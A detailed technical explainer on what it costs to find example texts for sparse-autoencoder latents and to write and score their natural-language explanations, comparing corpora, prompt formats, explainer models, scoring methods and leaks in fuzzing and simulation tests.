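These are averages. If firings were independent, almost half the latents of a given frequency would still have fewer than 40 firings by that point, and reading about 30% more text would reduce that share to one in 20. In practice, firings come in clusters. For example, a text about an obscure bridge is likely to mention it several times. Forty firings may come from only ten documents, so finding 40 different texts takes longer than the table suggests.

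The corpora in common use are much too short to provide enough examples for the latents in the lower rows. With 10 million tokens, a latent has to fire at least once per 250,000 tokens to supply 40 examples. Neuronpedia's page for a dictionary on the small model Pythia-70M uses 32,768 passages of 128 tokens, or 4.2 million tokens, so a latent would have to fire about once per 100,000 tokens. *SAE Interprets MoE* used far more text and needed only ten excerpts per latent, so a latent that fired once per 150 million tokens could supply enough.

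Many latents in real dictionaries fire too rarely to supply enough example texts. In Paulo and colleagues' 10-million-token sample, an average of 30% of latents in each 131,000-latent dictionary on Gemma 2 9B fired at most 200 times, including the 15% that never fired. In the 16,000-latent dictionaries, only about 10% fired fewer than 200 times.

The samples that researchers use to measure firing frequencies are also too small to catch the rarest latents. Lieberum and colleagues used about 20 million tokens, and McDougall and colleagues about 51 million. Rarity does not seem to make a latent harder to explain. On Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues found that frequent latents scored slightly lower, so leaving the rare ones unlabeled is not an attractive solution.

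The problem gets worse as dictionaries get wider. The average firing frequency is the number of latents active per token divided by the total number of latents. With 60 active out of 131,072, the average latent fires once in about 2,200 tokens. In the largest dictionary of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, with fewer than 300 active out of 12 million working latents, the average latent fires less than once in 40,000 tokens. If the number active per token stays the same, a dictionary ten times as wide needs a corpus ten times as long to give as many examples per latent. The encoder also needs ten times as much compute per token. The total compute for encoding therefore grows with the square of the width, while the compute for writing explanations grows only in proportion to the width.

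At today's widths, encoding takes so little compute that this hardly matters. It would matter for a billion-latent dictionary, which by Anthropic's rule could represent once-in-a-billion concepts. On one layer of Kimi K2, the encoder of such a dictionary would have about 7 trillion weights, over 200 times as many as the model uses per token. Encoding 40 billion tokens would take nearly twice the compute used to train GPT-3. If the GPUs handled this work only as efficiently as they ran Kimi K2, it would cost about $2.5 million at the 2024 price. The cost may be several times lower, because large, regular multiplications suit GPUs well. Even so, finding the examples could well cost more than explaining the latents, which would come to $200,000 at the price Paulo and colleagues give for their method, $200 per million latents.

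A team could avoid some of this computation. In SAEs that compute each latent independently, the encoder can skip any latent that already has enough examples, which would happen early for the more common latents. Methods that explain a latent without example texts would avoid the corpus scan altogether.

### Choosing the text

Switching to a different text collection often takes less compute to find examples than processing more of the same one. Paulo and colleagues first used RedPajama-v2, which consists mostly of web pages. When they switched to a version of the Pile, a mixed collection closer to the SAEs' training data, the share of latents that fired fewer than 200 times fell from 30% to 15%. They suspect that wide dictionaries learn more latents specific to their training data, which would explain why the 16,000-latent dictionaries did better on web pages than the wider ones.

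Fewer latents also failed to fire on the same web text when the passages were longer. Some latents probably depend on much earlier text and cannot fire in a short passage. Lieberum and colleagues found indirect support for this when they measured SAE reconstruction error at each token position. The error was close to zero on the opening tokens and rose quickly over the next few. In the residual stream it kept rising before leveling off, which suggests that activations become more complex as the model has more text to use.

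Long passages help to find these latents but not to explain them, because Paulo and colleagues still gave their explainer only 32 tokens around each firing. They expect their pipeline to do badly on latents that depend on more context. Using longer excerpts would mean giving the explainer fewer of them or paying for a more capable model.

The corpus for a chat model also needs some conversations. Choi and colleagues combined a public collection of a million chatbot conversations with text from a 10-billion-token sample of the web. They put the standard opening of a Llama chat before each web excerpt so that the model would process it as a user message. Each excerpt had only 65 tokens of web text, which reduces the computation but rules out anything that depends on a long document.

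McDougall and colleagues adapted the SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma 3 using conversations in which the user prompts came from public datasets and the Gemma models wrote the responses. These conversations show the model in the situation that people usually want to understand, but generating them adds to the cost. For a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens before it answers, producing the corpus may cost much more than recording the activations.

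For latents that fire on rare subjects, using a specialist corpus can greatly reduce the amount of text needed. If a latent fires once in a billion tokens of web text but once in a million tokens of chemistry papers, collecting 40 examples takes 40 million tokens instead of 40 billion, or five minutes instead of 79 hours at Goodfire's speed. However, the team has to guess the right subject in advance, and the choice of corpus can bias the explanation. A latent that fires on the word "culture" in any sense would fire in microbiology papers mostly on bacterial cultures, so examples from those papers alone would give the explainer little evidence of the other senses. Adding a random sample of the latent's firings on general text would reveal those senses, but a latent that rarely fires outside the specialist corpus may not have enough such firings to check.

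## Writing the explanations

In the simplest setup, the explainer handles each latent in a single request. The cost depends on how much text the explainer reads and writes, and on the price per token.

### What the explainer reads

Paulo and colleagues begin their prompt by casting the explainer as "a meticulous AI researcher" and asking for a concise description of what the marked text has in common. The explainer must not list several possible explanations or mention the markers, and it must put its answer on the last line, where a program can find it.

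Worked samples then show the format. In one of them, three excerpts contain the idioms "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". Double angle brackets enclose each idiom, and a list after each excerpt gives the strength of each firing token, such as 5 for "over" and 9 for "moon". The sample ends with an example explanation, "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." The 40 excerpts for the latent being explained follow the samples. At 32 tokens each, they total 1,280 tokens, not counting the brackets and lists.

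Bills and colleagues had used a bulkier format, which put every token on its own line next to its activation. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured both formats on latents from GPT-2 small. Five excerpts in the line-by-line format took 457 tokens, while 20 excerpts with brackets took 524. The brackets therefore fit four times as many excerpts into about 15% more tokens. Choi and colleagues also got better descriptions by marking the firing tokens than by listing activations, and they suspect that the numbers break up the text and make it harder to follow.

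Some newer prompts add other evidence. The prompt in *SAE Interprets MoE* includes the latent's layer, which the explainer should use only as a tiebreaker. If a latent mainly makes certain output tokens more likely, the explainer writes the label in the fixed form "Say X". It can also answer "Uninterpretable" when it finds no consistent pattern. That option is useful in a large dictionary, where nobody will read most of the labels closely enough to notice that a plausible one is a guess.

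### What one explanation costs

The price of a request is:

**price = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price**

In July 2024, EleutherAI measured the token counts for an earlier, shorter version of its prompt. The instructions and samples took 397 tokens, the excerpts about 566, and the explanation about 30. GPT-4o-mini cost $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, so one explanation cost:

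963 × $0.00000015 + 30 × $0.0000006 ≈ $0.00016

Writing explanations with the same prompt costs $160 per million latents with GPT-4o-mini and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About nine-tenths of the GPT-4o-mini cost is for input tokens, so the number and length of the excerpts affect the cost much more than the length of the explanation.

Boggust and colleagues reported almost the same price in October 2025. Their three prompts cost between $0.00017 and $0.00021 per latent with GPT-4o-mini, and between $0.0028 and $0.0035 with GPT-4o. They assumed no discount for repeated text, so they treated these figures as upper bounds.

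EleutherAI's better-known estimates for 1.5 million GPT-2 latents are $1,300 with Llama 3.1 and $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they seem to include some scoring. Writing 1.5 million explanations with Claude would cost $5,100 at the price above, and checking each one against a single batch of five excerpts would bring the total to about $8,900. Scoring also accounts for most of the gap between these estimates and the $200,000 for earlier methods, since predicting an activation for every token in five excerpts would have cost $144,000 for the same latents with Claude.

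Paulo and colleagues put the price of a million explanations from Llama 3.1 70B at $200, which looks too low. Their estimates for scoring imply that the model cost about $0.34 per million tokens. At that rate, the 1,280 tokens of excerpts for each latent would cost about $440 per million latents, and adding instructions as long as EleutherAI's would raise the total to nearly $600. Explaining a billion latents would then cost nearly $600,000 rather than $200,000.

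Prices from 2026 vary mainly with the choice of explainer. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini for a single-prompt baseline. For each latent, the baseline used 727 tokens, took 7.4 seconds and cost $0.0002, compared with $0.0061 for the paper's agent, which runs experiments before settling on an explanation. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) used the much more capable GPT-5.2, with 40 excerpts per latent and about 4,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens per request. It gives a total of $0.0235 per latent, including scoring by a smaller model. At OpenAI's list prices for GPT-5.2, $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens, the explanation accounts for about one cent of this. That is around 60 times EleutherAI's price with GPT-4o-mini, because the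 prompt was four times as long and each token cost over ten times as much.

| Date | Source | Explainer | Price per million explanations | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | EleutherAI | GPT-4o-mini | $160 | Writing |
| July 2024 | EleutherAI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $3,400 | Writing |
| October 2024 | Choi and colleagues | Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini | $23,000 | 25 attempts at each explanation, plus scoring |
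| 2025 | Paulo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | $200 (probably nearer $600) | Writing |
| October 2025 | Boggust and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | $170–210 | Writing |
| October 2025 | Boggust and colleagues | GPT-4o | $2,800–3,500 | Writing |
| April 2026 | Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | $23,500 (about $9,800 for writing) | Writing and scoring |
| May 2026 | Marin-Llobet and Ferrando | GPT-4o-mini | $200 | Writing |

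Newer models are not necessarily cheaper. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando list GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, at $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.80 per million output tokens, slightly more than GPT-4o-mini. At those prices, explaining a million latents with prompts of about 1,000 tokens each would cost around $225. They list the full GPT-5.4 at $10 and $40, which would raise the cost to $11,300. The listed input price is nearly six times GPT-5.2's and may be a mistake, so $11,300 is best treated as an upper limit.

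Many researchers avoid these prices by running open-weight explainers on their own GPUs. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B each write one sentence per latent from up to 30 excerpts, then test each other's explanations. Much more capable models were available by then.

### Transluce's run: 25 attempts at every description

Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce generated many candidates for each explanation and kept only the best. In October 2024 they described all 458,752 neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They produced one description for each neuron's most positive activations and another for its most negative ones, for a total of 917,504.

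The explainer wrote 25 candidates for each description. Each request contained a different random selection of 10 to 20 top examples, to vary the candidates. A second model then scored each candidate by OpenAI's simulation method on 25 other excerpts, 20 strongly activating and five random. The best-scoring candidate became the description. This method is called best-of-k sampling, with k = 25.

One neuron in the last layer shows why extra attempts help. Its top examples included English text in capitals, a Russian sentence about datasets and an Italian one about black holes. Of five candidate explanations, one about technical or official documentation scored 0.01, one about certain capital letters scored 0.28, and one about word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86. With a single attempt, the team would probably have got a bad description.

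Generating the 22.9 million candidates took 50.8 billion input tokens and 595 million output tokens, for which OpenAI charged $15,951. Scoring cost another $5,174, for a total of $21,125, or $0.046 per neuron and $0.023 per description. The team used eight machines with eight A100s each, so the 2,891 GPU-hours of scoring would have taken about 45 hours with all 64 GPUs running.

On average, each candidate used 2,214 input tokens and 26 output tokens, and cost $0.0007. Generating one candidate per description would have cost only about $640. The bill is exactly twice what these tokens would have cost at GPT-4o-mini's standard price, probably because the team used a fine-tuned copy and OpenAI charged more for fine-tuned models.

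Most of the cost came from processing similar excerpts 25 times. A server that draws 25 answers from one prompt has to process the prompt only once. If OpenAI had billed the run that way, the API cost per description would have fallen from $0.017 to about $0.0014. But the candidate descriptions would have been less varied, so it would have been less likely that one of them was good.

Even at the full price, the process was far cheaper than human labor. An expert wrote descriptions for 100 neurons, with access to the scorer and about three attempts at each. The expert's descriptions scored 0.55 on average, compared with 0.61 for the automated ones. The scorer was trained on descriptions written by a similar explainer, which may have given the automated ones an advantage, but they also scored higher (0.38 to 0.34) when an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B did the scoring. The expert spent 3.6 minutes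 on each neuron. At that pace, all 917,504 descriptions would have taken 55,000 hours, or about 27 years of full-time work.

### Training a cheaper explainer

Sampling more candidates has diminishing returns. Choi and colleagues found that the average score of the best candidate follows a power law that levels off at a limit:

score ≈ limit − b × k^(−c)

Here b and c are positive constants. A curve fitted to the results for up to 25 candidates correctly predicted the scores for 26 to 50. The first few extra candidates brought the largest gains, but the cost rises in proportion to k.

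The team raised the limit by distillation, in this case fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on its own best outputs. The model wrote 50 candidates for each description of 2,000 neurons, and the team trained it on the best candidates so that a single attempt would more often resemble the best of many. They used this distilled model for the full run.

Without the training, GPT-4o-mini would need 150 attempts to match the score the distilled model reached with 50. Each attempt cost twice as much with the distilled model, so the API bill fell by only about a third, but the scorer also had two-thirds fewer candidates to check. The training examples were cheap to produce, since 200,000 candidates with prompts of similar length would cost about $70 at the standard price.

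Choi and colleagues used descriptions of 8,000 neurons from the finished run to train Llama 3.1 8B as an explainer. It scored slightly higher than the distilled GPT-4o-mini, although it was no larger than the model whose neurons it described. The team still used GPT-4o-mini for the full database because they had too few GPUs to run Llama as quickly. Generating all 22.9 million candidates with the 8B model would take about 1,800 A100-hours, based on a rough count of operations and GPUs running at 40% of their peak speed. At the price the team paid for scoring, that would cost $3,300, about a fifth of the API bill.

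Distillation makes the explainer depend on the scorer, however, because the scorer selects the explainer's training examples. Choi and colleagues warn that their fine-tuned scorer may have learned associations between wording and activations that people would not recognize. An explainer trained on its selections could then learn to write descriptions that score well but are less informative to people. Choosing the best of 25 candidates also slightly inflates the winner's score, because some candidates happen to fit the test excerpts. On 100 neurons, scores on fresh excerpts differed by 0.04 on average.

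### What improves an explanation, and what only adds to the bill

Paulo and colleagues changed one setting at a time and measured the results on more than 500 latents. They used both yes-or-no tests, fuzzing (which concerns the marked tokens) and detection (which concerns the whole excerpt). Explanations assigned at random had a median score of 0.51 on both.

| Change | Fuzzing | Detection | Effect on the price of writing |
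|---|---|---|---|
| 10 excerpts → 40 | 0.73 → 0.76 | 0.71 → 0.74 | More than doubles |
| 40 excerpts → 60 | 0.76 → 0.75 | 0.74 → 0.73 | Rises by over a third |
| Strongest excerpts → excerpts of all strengths | 0.73 → 0.77 | 0.72 → 0.74 | None |
| Llama 3.1 8B → 70B | 0.70 → 0.76 | 0.70 → 0.74 | About nine times the computation |
| Llama 3.1 70B → Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 → 0.75 | 0.74 → 0.75 | About nine times |
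| Adding chain of thought | 0.76 → 0.76 | 0.74 → 0.73 | More output tokens |

Better sampling helps as much as any other change and adds no cost. However, a third test, which compares the explanation with the excerpts using an embedding model, slightly favored the strongest excerpts, so the advantage of better sampling depends partly on how one measures quality. Showing the explainer more excerpts also helps, up to about 40. Increasing the explainer from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters improved the explanations, but switching from the 70-billion-parameter model to Claude 3.5 Sonnet made almost no difference, though Paulo and colleagues note that they had not tuned their prompt for Claude.

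Chain of thought, in which the explainer writes out its reasoning first, did not help in any of the three projects that tried it. EleutherAI found that it led models to focus on irrelevant details and write vague explanations. It lowered scores in Choi and colleagues' tests, possibly because the candidate explanations became less varied. It is also expensive, since output tokens cost several times as much as input tokens. With GPT-4o-mini, 250 tokens of reasoning would nearly double the price of an explanation. All these tests used 2024 models that were prompted to reason, so the result may not hold for newer models trained to reason.

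Longer prompts can make the descriptions worse. Choi and colleagues got their best scores with a single worked example, and adding more lowered the scores.

A good prompt can also make up for a cheaper model. Boggust and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o, at about 17 times the price, for both writing and scoring explanations. One of their measures, clarity, tests whether a model given only the explanation can write text that activates the latent. Switching to GPT-4o raised clarity from 0.45 to 0.59 with the line-by-line format and five excerpts, but only from 0.71 to 0.73 with brackets and 20 excerpts.

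The main proposal of *Semantic Regexes* is to have the explainer write a pattern instead of an ordinary explanation, using a small formal language that distinguishes exact strings, forms of a word, and categories of meaning. This costs about the same as an ordinary explanation. The patterns scored lower than the best ordinary explanations on most measures, but they were more consistent. When the explainer saw different samples of the same latent's excerpts, it wrote identical patterns 34% of the time, whereas ordinary explanations from the bracketed format never matched exactly. Two latents that fire on "Advertisement" in different layers of Gemma-2-2B also received the same pattern. Consistent labels would make it easier to find the duplicates that inflate large dictionaries.

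A cheap explainer may write less precise labels than an expensive one and still get similar scores, because the tests can miss the difference. Neuronpedia has two labels for one latent in Llama 3.1 8B. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small and cheap model, wrote "databases and data collection". OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini wrote that the latent responds to sentences that list or define what a resource contains, often with verbs such as "includes". The models had different prompts, which may explain some of the difference. But a test that mostly contrasts activating excerpts with random text could give both labels a good score, since random text is rarely about databases. The extra precision would matter more for distinguishing this latent from similar ones, and a wider dictionary has more of those.

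Proteins offer a stricter check, because biologists have already annotated many of their parts. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 describe latents from a model that predicts protein structures, and compared the descriptions with these annotations. They checked 17 latents whose examples had already passed a test for a recognizable pattern. Claude always named the right amino acid, which the prompt had highlighted. Its claims about the context, such as that the amino acid helps bind zinc, held up in only 11 of the 16 cases that the researchers could test.

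## Scoring the explanations

Checking an explanation usually costs much more than writing it. Paulo and colleagues estimate that fuzzing, one of the cheaper tests, costs about $0.0068 per latent with Llama 3.1 70B and 100 test excerpts, which is 34 times the $0.0002 they give for writing the explanation. If writing costs nearer $0.0006, as their token prices suggest, the ratio is about 11. EleutherAI's prices from July 2024 imply a ratio of about 15.

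The number of requests accounts for much of the difference. The explainer reads its 40 excerpts in one request, but the scorer reads its 100 excerpts in 20 requests of five, each repeating the same instructions and worked examples. If a provider charged a tenth of the usual price for this repeated text, fuzzing would cost about $0.0024 per latent.

A thorough check costs even more. Paulo and colleagues scored each explanation in their experiments on 100 activating and 100 non-activating excerpts. At their prices, running two tests on that many excerpts would cost about 2.5 cents per latent.

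Scoring is also slower than writing explanations. On the same setup, EleutherAI took three seconds to write an explanation and 4.3 seconds to judge five excerpts. At that rate, judging 100 excerpts would take about 86 seconds.

### How each method works

**Simulation**, OpenAI's original method, has the scorer predict the latent's activation on every token from the explanation, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between these predictions, p, and the true activations, a, over all the test texts:

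**score = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) ÷ √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)**

Here ā and p̄ are the averages of the activations and the predictions. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means they are unrelated.

The scorer can predict the activations in two ways. In the token-by-token version, it writes a number for each token in turn, which is slow and expensive. In the all-at-once version, the prompt contains the whole text with the word "unknown" in place of every activation. The scorer writes almost nothing, because a program reads the probability that the model gives to each number from 0 to 10 at each position and takes the weighted average. This version needs access to the model's probabilities for prompt tokens, which the providers of the best closed models do not offer.

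Simulation tends to score overly broad explanations too highly. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A scorer given only the explanation "the word stop" would predict activity on every "stop" and could still get a high correlation, because researchers usually run the test on a few texts where the latent fires strongly.

**Detection** asks a simpler question. The scorer receives the explanation and five excerpts with no tokens marked, and answers 1 or 0 for each, depending on whether it expects the latent to fire anywhere in the excerpt. A common way to score the answers is:

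**balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating excerpts accepted + share of non-activating excerpts rejected)**

Guessing gives 0.5.

**Fuzzing** uses the same yes-or-no format and the same formula, but each excerpt has some tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether all the marked tokens fit the explanation. In some excerpts the latent fires on the marked tokens, and in others it does not. If the explanation is about positions in American football, for instance, the scorer should accept an excerpt with "tight end" marked and reject one with "about" marked.

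**Embedding scoring** does without a large language model. A small model turns the explanation and each excerpt into lists of numbers, and a program measures how similar the lists are. The score is the probability that a random activating excerpt is more similar to the explanation than a random non-activating one:

**score = P(similarity(explanation, activating excerpt) > similarity(explanation, non-activating excerpt))**

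Paulo and colleagues used an embedding model with 400 million parameters, and one with 7 billion gave no significant improvement.

**Surprisal scoring** measures how much the explanation z helps a language model predict an excerpt x, compared with a stock explanation z₀, "Various unrelated sentences":

**value of the explanation = log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)**

A good explanation should help more on activating excerpts than on non-activating ones. The final score is again the probability that a random activating excerpt gets a higher value than a random non-activating one.

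**Intervention scoring** tests what the latent does to the model's output. The subject model continues 30 short prompts by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the latent artificially strengthened. The scorer then rates how likely the explanation is, given each continuation:

**score = average log p(z | altered text) − average log p(z | normal text)**

A strong enough push can make any latent easy to describe, because the model then produces the same few words whatever the prompt. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare latents only at equal strength, measured by how far the push shifts the model's predicted probabilities. They have to search for the right push for each latent, and they don't report what this search costs. The subject model must generate text for every latent, so the cost of this method grows with the size of the subject model, unlike the cost of the other five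 methods.

EleutherAI also tried a reverse test, in which a language model wrote ten texts based on an explanation and the researchers checked whether the latent fired on them. For a significant fraction of explanations, the latent did not fire.

### What each method costs

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 latents on 100 excerpts each. The token counts are per latent, and the prices include no discount for repeated text.

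| Method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost with Llama 3.1 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 4,000 | None | About $50, with an embedding model instead | – |
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

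The $31,500 figure is hypothetical because Claude's provider does not give access to the probabilities that the all-at-once version needs. Anyone who wants Claude to simulate activations has to pay for the token-by-token version.

Paying for a better scorer makes more sense for simulation than for the yes-or-no tests, fuzzing and detection. On the same explanations, Claude's median simulation score was 0.33 and Llama's was 0.29, but the two models gave the same fuzzing score, and Claude's detection score was slightly lower. The practical choice may therefore be between simulation with Claude and fuzzing with Llama, and the first costs more than 300 times as much. Using the smaller Llama 3.1 8B lowered the fuzzing score from 0.76 to 0.70 and the detection score from 0.74 to 0.70. EleutherAI found that scores from smaller and larger scorers correlate, so a team could in principle correct for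 a weaker scorer.

Simulation can be cheap for a team with its own specialized scorer. Choi and colleagues ran their fine-tuned simulator on rented GPUs for about $23 per 100,000 descriptions, with 25 excerpts per description.

### Do the scores agree with people, and with each other?

Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 explanations against 700 excerpts on a four-point scale. The lowest rating meant the explanation was unrelated to the text, and the highest meant it correctly described which tokens activate the feature. The rank correlation between the explanations' human ratings and their automated scores was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection, 0.34 for surprisal and 0.32 for embedding.

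These figures rest on only 81 explanations, so each has a margin of error of more than 0.1. Fuzzing's lead over simulation and detection could be chance, but its lead over embedding is probably real. The comparison may also favor fuzzing, because the raters, like a fuzzing scorer, were judging whether the explanation fitted particular tokens. Even so, the two yes-or-no tests did about as well as simulation at less than a fifth of the price. Embedding costs less than a tenth as much as either of them, but it seems suitable only for a first pass to filter out very bad explanations.

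The same explanation can score very differently on different tests. One latent in Gemma 2 9B fires on words like "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because…". The explainer described it as verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal tone. This explanation scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because a scorer that sees "is" marked can easily accept it. It scored only 0.43 on detection, because such verbs appear in most English sentences and the explanation doesn't specify which ones activate the latent. Another explanation, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, which requires the scorer to work out which part of the address activates the latent.

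Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one test for this reason. Using fuzzing and detection together would cost about $1,260 per 100,000 latents with Llama, roughly a third of the cost of the cheapest simulation.

Fuzzing looks worse on repeatability. van der Ben and colleagues measured the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents rather than arbitrary choices in the test, so a value of 1 means perfectly repeatable scores. When they reworded the explanations without changing the meaning, the share for detection was 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.93 on the larger Apertus-8B, but for fuzzing it was only 0.24 and 0.27. Fuzzing scores therefore depend heavily on phrasing, which is a serious flaw in a test of meaning. EleutherAI had noticed another problem in 2024, when its scorer almost always failed to recognize excerpts with the wrong tokens marked.

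Detection scores can vary widely with the examples used. When van der Ben and colleagues drew new random examples, the scores' repeatability was only 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus. They suggest repeating the test on several draws and treating scores with repeatability below 0.5 as unreliable. If the errors in different draws are independent, a team would have to average about five draws on Pythia, or 13 on Apertus, to reach 0.5. Scoring would cost more by the same factor, cancelling most of detection's savings over simulation.

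### A scorer at a tenth of the price

The lowest published price for detection is $58 per 100,000 latents, with 100 excerpts of 32 tokens, compared with the $588 that Paulo and colleagues estimated for Llama. The $58 figure is from *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, October 2026), which used Jev, a commercial "typed decision model" that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text.

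Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output. At that price, $58 pays for about 13,800 tokens per latent, not many fewer than the 17,000 in the Llama estimate. So most of the saving comes from the lower price per token, and an ordinary language model at a similar price would save nearly as much.

The savings are smaller for simulation because Jev needs a separate question for every token, and each question repeats the rating scale. Simulation with Jev cost $931 per 100,000 latents on a two-level scale and $2,222 on a ten-level scale, compared with $3,600 for Llama.

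On 50 latents from GPT-2 small, Jev's balanced accuracy in detection was 0.80. It fell to 0.50 when Chen paired the latents with the wrong explanations, so Jev was clearly using them. Nobody has run the detection test with a large language model on the same excerpts, so it is hard to say how much quality is lost by using the cheaper Jev. In fuzzing, Jev scored 0.797, about the same as Llama 3.1 70B (0.790) and below Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.841).

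Jev has no open substitute yet. Its developer has not disclosed how it works or what data it was trained on, and two open typed decision models did no better at simulation when given the right explanations than when given the wrong ones.

### High scores without reading the explanation

Chen's main finding is that the test excerpts can reveal the answers. Chen examined the results of 1,001 past fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, covering 500 random latents from a GPT-2 small dictionary. The language models that did the scoring, mostly Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.838. A one-line rule reached 0.979 without using the explanation, by answering yes whenever the middle token of the excerpt was marked.

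The rule works because of how the software prepares the excerpts. It cuts each activating excerpt to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which falls on the middle token 91% of the time. When it does, that token is almost always marked. For non-activating excerpts, the software picks which tokens to mark at random but resets the random number generator to the same seed for each one, so the marks land in the same places in every excerpt and almost never in the middle.

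The number of marks also reveals which excerpts are activating. Non-activating excerpts average 3.6 marks and activating ones 1.9, because the software uses a looser threshold to decide how many tokens to mark in non-activating excerpts. A rule that only counts the marks reached 0.969.

Chen gives a formula for how well any such rule can do:

**best balanced accuracy = ½ × (1 + D)**

D measures how much the marks differ between the two kinds of excerpt. It is 0 if the marks follow the same pattern in both and 1 if the patterns never overlap. At D = 0, no rule based on the marks can beat guessing. An accuracy of 0.979 requires a D of about 0.96, so the patterns in the stored tests barely overlap.

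Neuronpedia does not record which tokens it marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. If the reconstruction used the wrong random seed, the marks in the non-activating excerpts were in other places. With those marks placed at random, the middle-token rule would score 0.880 on average and would beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 tests. But the counting rule does not depend on where the marks are, and its score of 0.969 is enough to support the main finding.

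Other pipelines leak the answer in other ways. EleutherAI's delphi library no longer centers its excerpts by default, but it marks the 25th of the 32 tokens in every non-activating excerpt, and a rule that checks this token reaches 0.978. Of the 50 test excerpts that Chen examined for each latent, delphi had also shown 10 to the explainer as examples.

Simulation is also vulnerable, because a simulator can get a respectable correlation just by telling texts that strongly activate a neuron from random ones, without knowing which tokens activate it. OpenAI's published data from 2023 list the five strongest texts for each neuron first. On 400 of these neurons, predicting activity throughout the first five texts and none in the rest gives a correlation of 0.227, while GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160. GPT-4 could not see the order of the texts, so it could not have used this shortcut.

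There is little sign that the language models used as scorers exploited the flaw in the fuzzing tests. Chen found 16 excerpts per scorer in which relying on the middle token would have given the wrong answer, and the scorers got most of them right. They may have counted the marks, since they did better on latents where counting marks also worked well, but this pattern could have other causes.

The flaw has not been shown to change which latents score best either. Chen had Jev simulate 49 latents on both the stored excerpts and fresh text, and the two rankings correlated at 0.73. The average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331 on the fresh text, but the fresh excerpts were also longer and more of them were random.

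The danger is greater for a scorer trained on such data. Chen trained a 23-million-parameter model on the stored excerpts to predict which tokens fire, and it scored 0.526 on latents it had not seen. The same model trained without explanations scored 0.438, so the excerpts alone could account for more than four-fifths of the score. On fresh text, the version trained with explanations fell to 0.193. This experiment suggests that training a small scorer, an obvious way to cut the cost of labeling a large dictionary, could produce high scores that are poor evidence of the labels' quality.

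Chen proposes cutting excerpts at random positions, so the peak can fall anywhere. On these excerpts, always predicting the middle token gave a correlation of 0.003, while Jev scored 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with the wrong ones. For fuzzing, the software could copy the number and positions of the marks from activating excerpts to non-activating ones. In theory, this would make every rule based on marks alone useless, but Chen has not built or tested these excerpts.

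Alongside the language model's score, researchers should also publish the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation. This would cost almost nothing, since the rules require no model calls. Repeating the test with shuffled explanations does require model calls, but a sample of a few hundred latents would be enough for a whole dictionary.

### Trained and random models score alike

A test with no such leaks can still give high scores to latents that reveal nothing about what the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B then explained and scored 100 latents from each SAE.

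In many settings, fuzzing scores were similar for the trained and random models, and detection scores were much the same. The gap narrowed as model size increased, which is a concern for using these scores on frontier models. As a control, the researchers replaced each token's input with fresh random noise each time it appeared. Scores then fell to near chance, which shows that the test can at least be used to identify latents with no pattern.

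A random network preserves information about which word is in its input, so an SAE can still learn latents for individual words. Such latents are usually easy to explain, and their explanations score well. But the explainer missed the pattern in one latent from a random copy of the largest model. The latent fired on "Stark" in texts about Starkville, a lighting company and Tony Stark, and the explainer described it as firing on nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

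Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if latents there respond to more abstract features. In the models with random weights, it stayed low, and the latents with a wider spread tended to score worse. Only the trained models had latents that fired on many different tokens and still had good explanations.

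Other researchers largely accepted the result but disputed how much it shows about SAEs. In a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter blamed the scoring and was willing to bet that latents from random networks are much worse. The thread also quotes Bricken and colleagues, who could find no sensible explanations for latents in their untrained network that weren't specific to a single token. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

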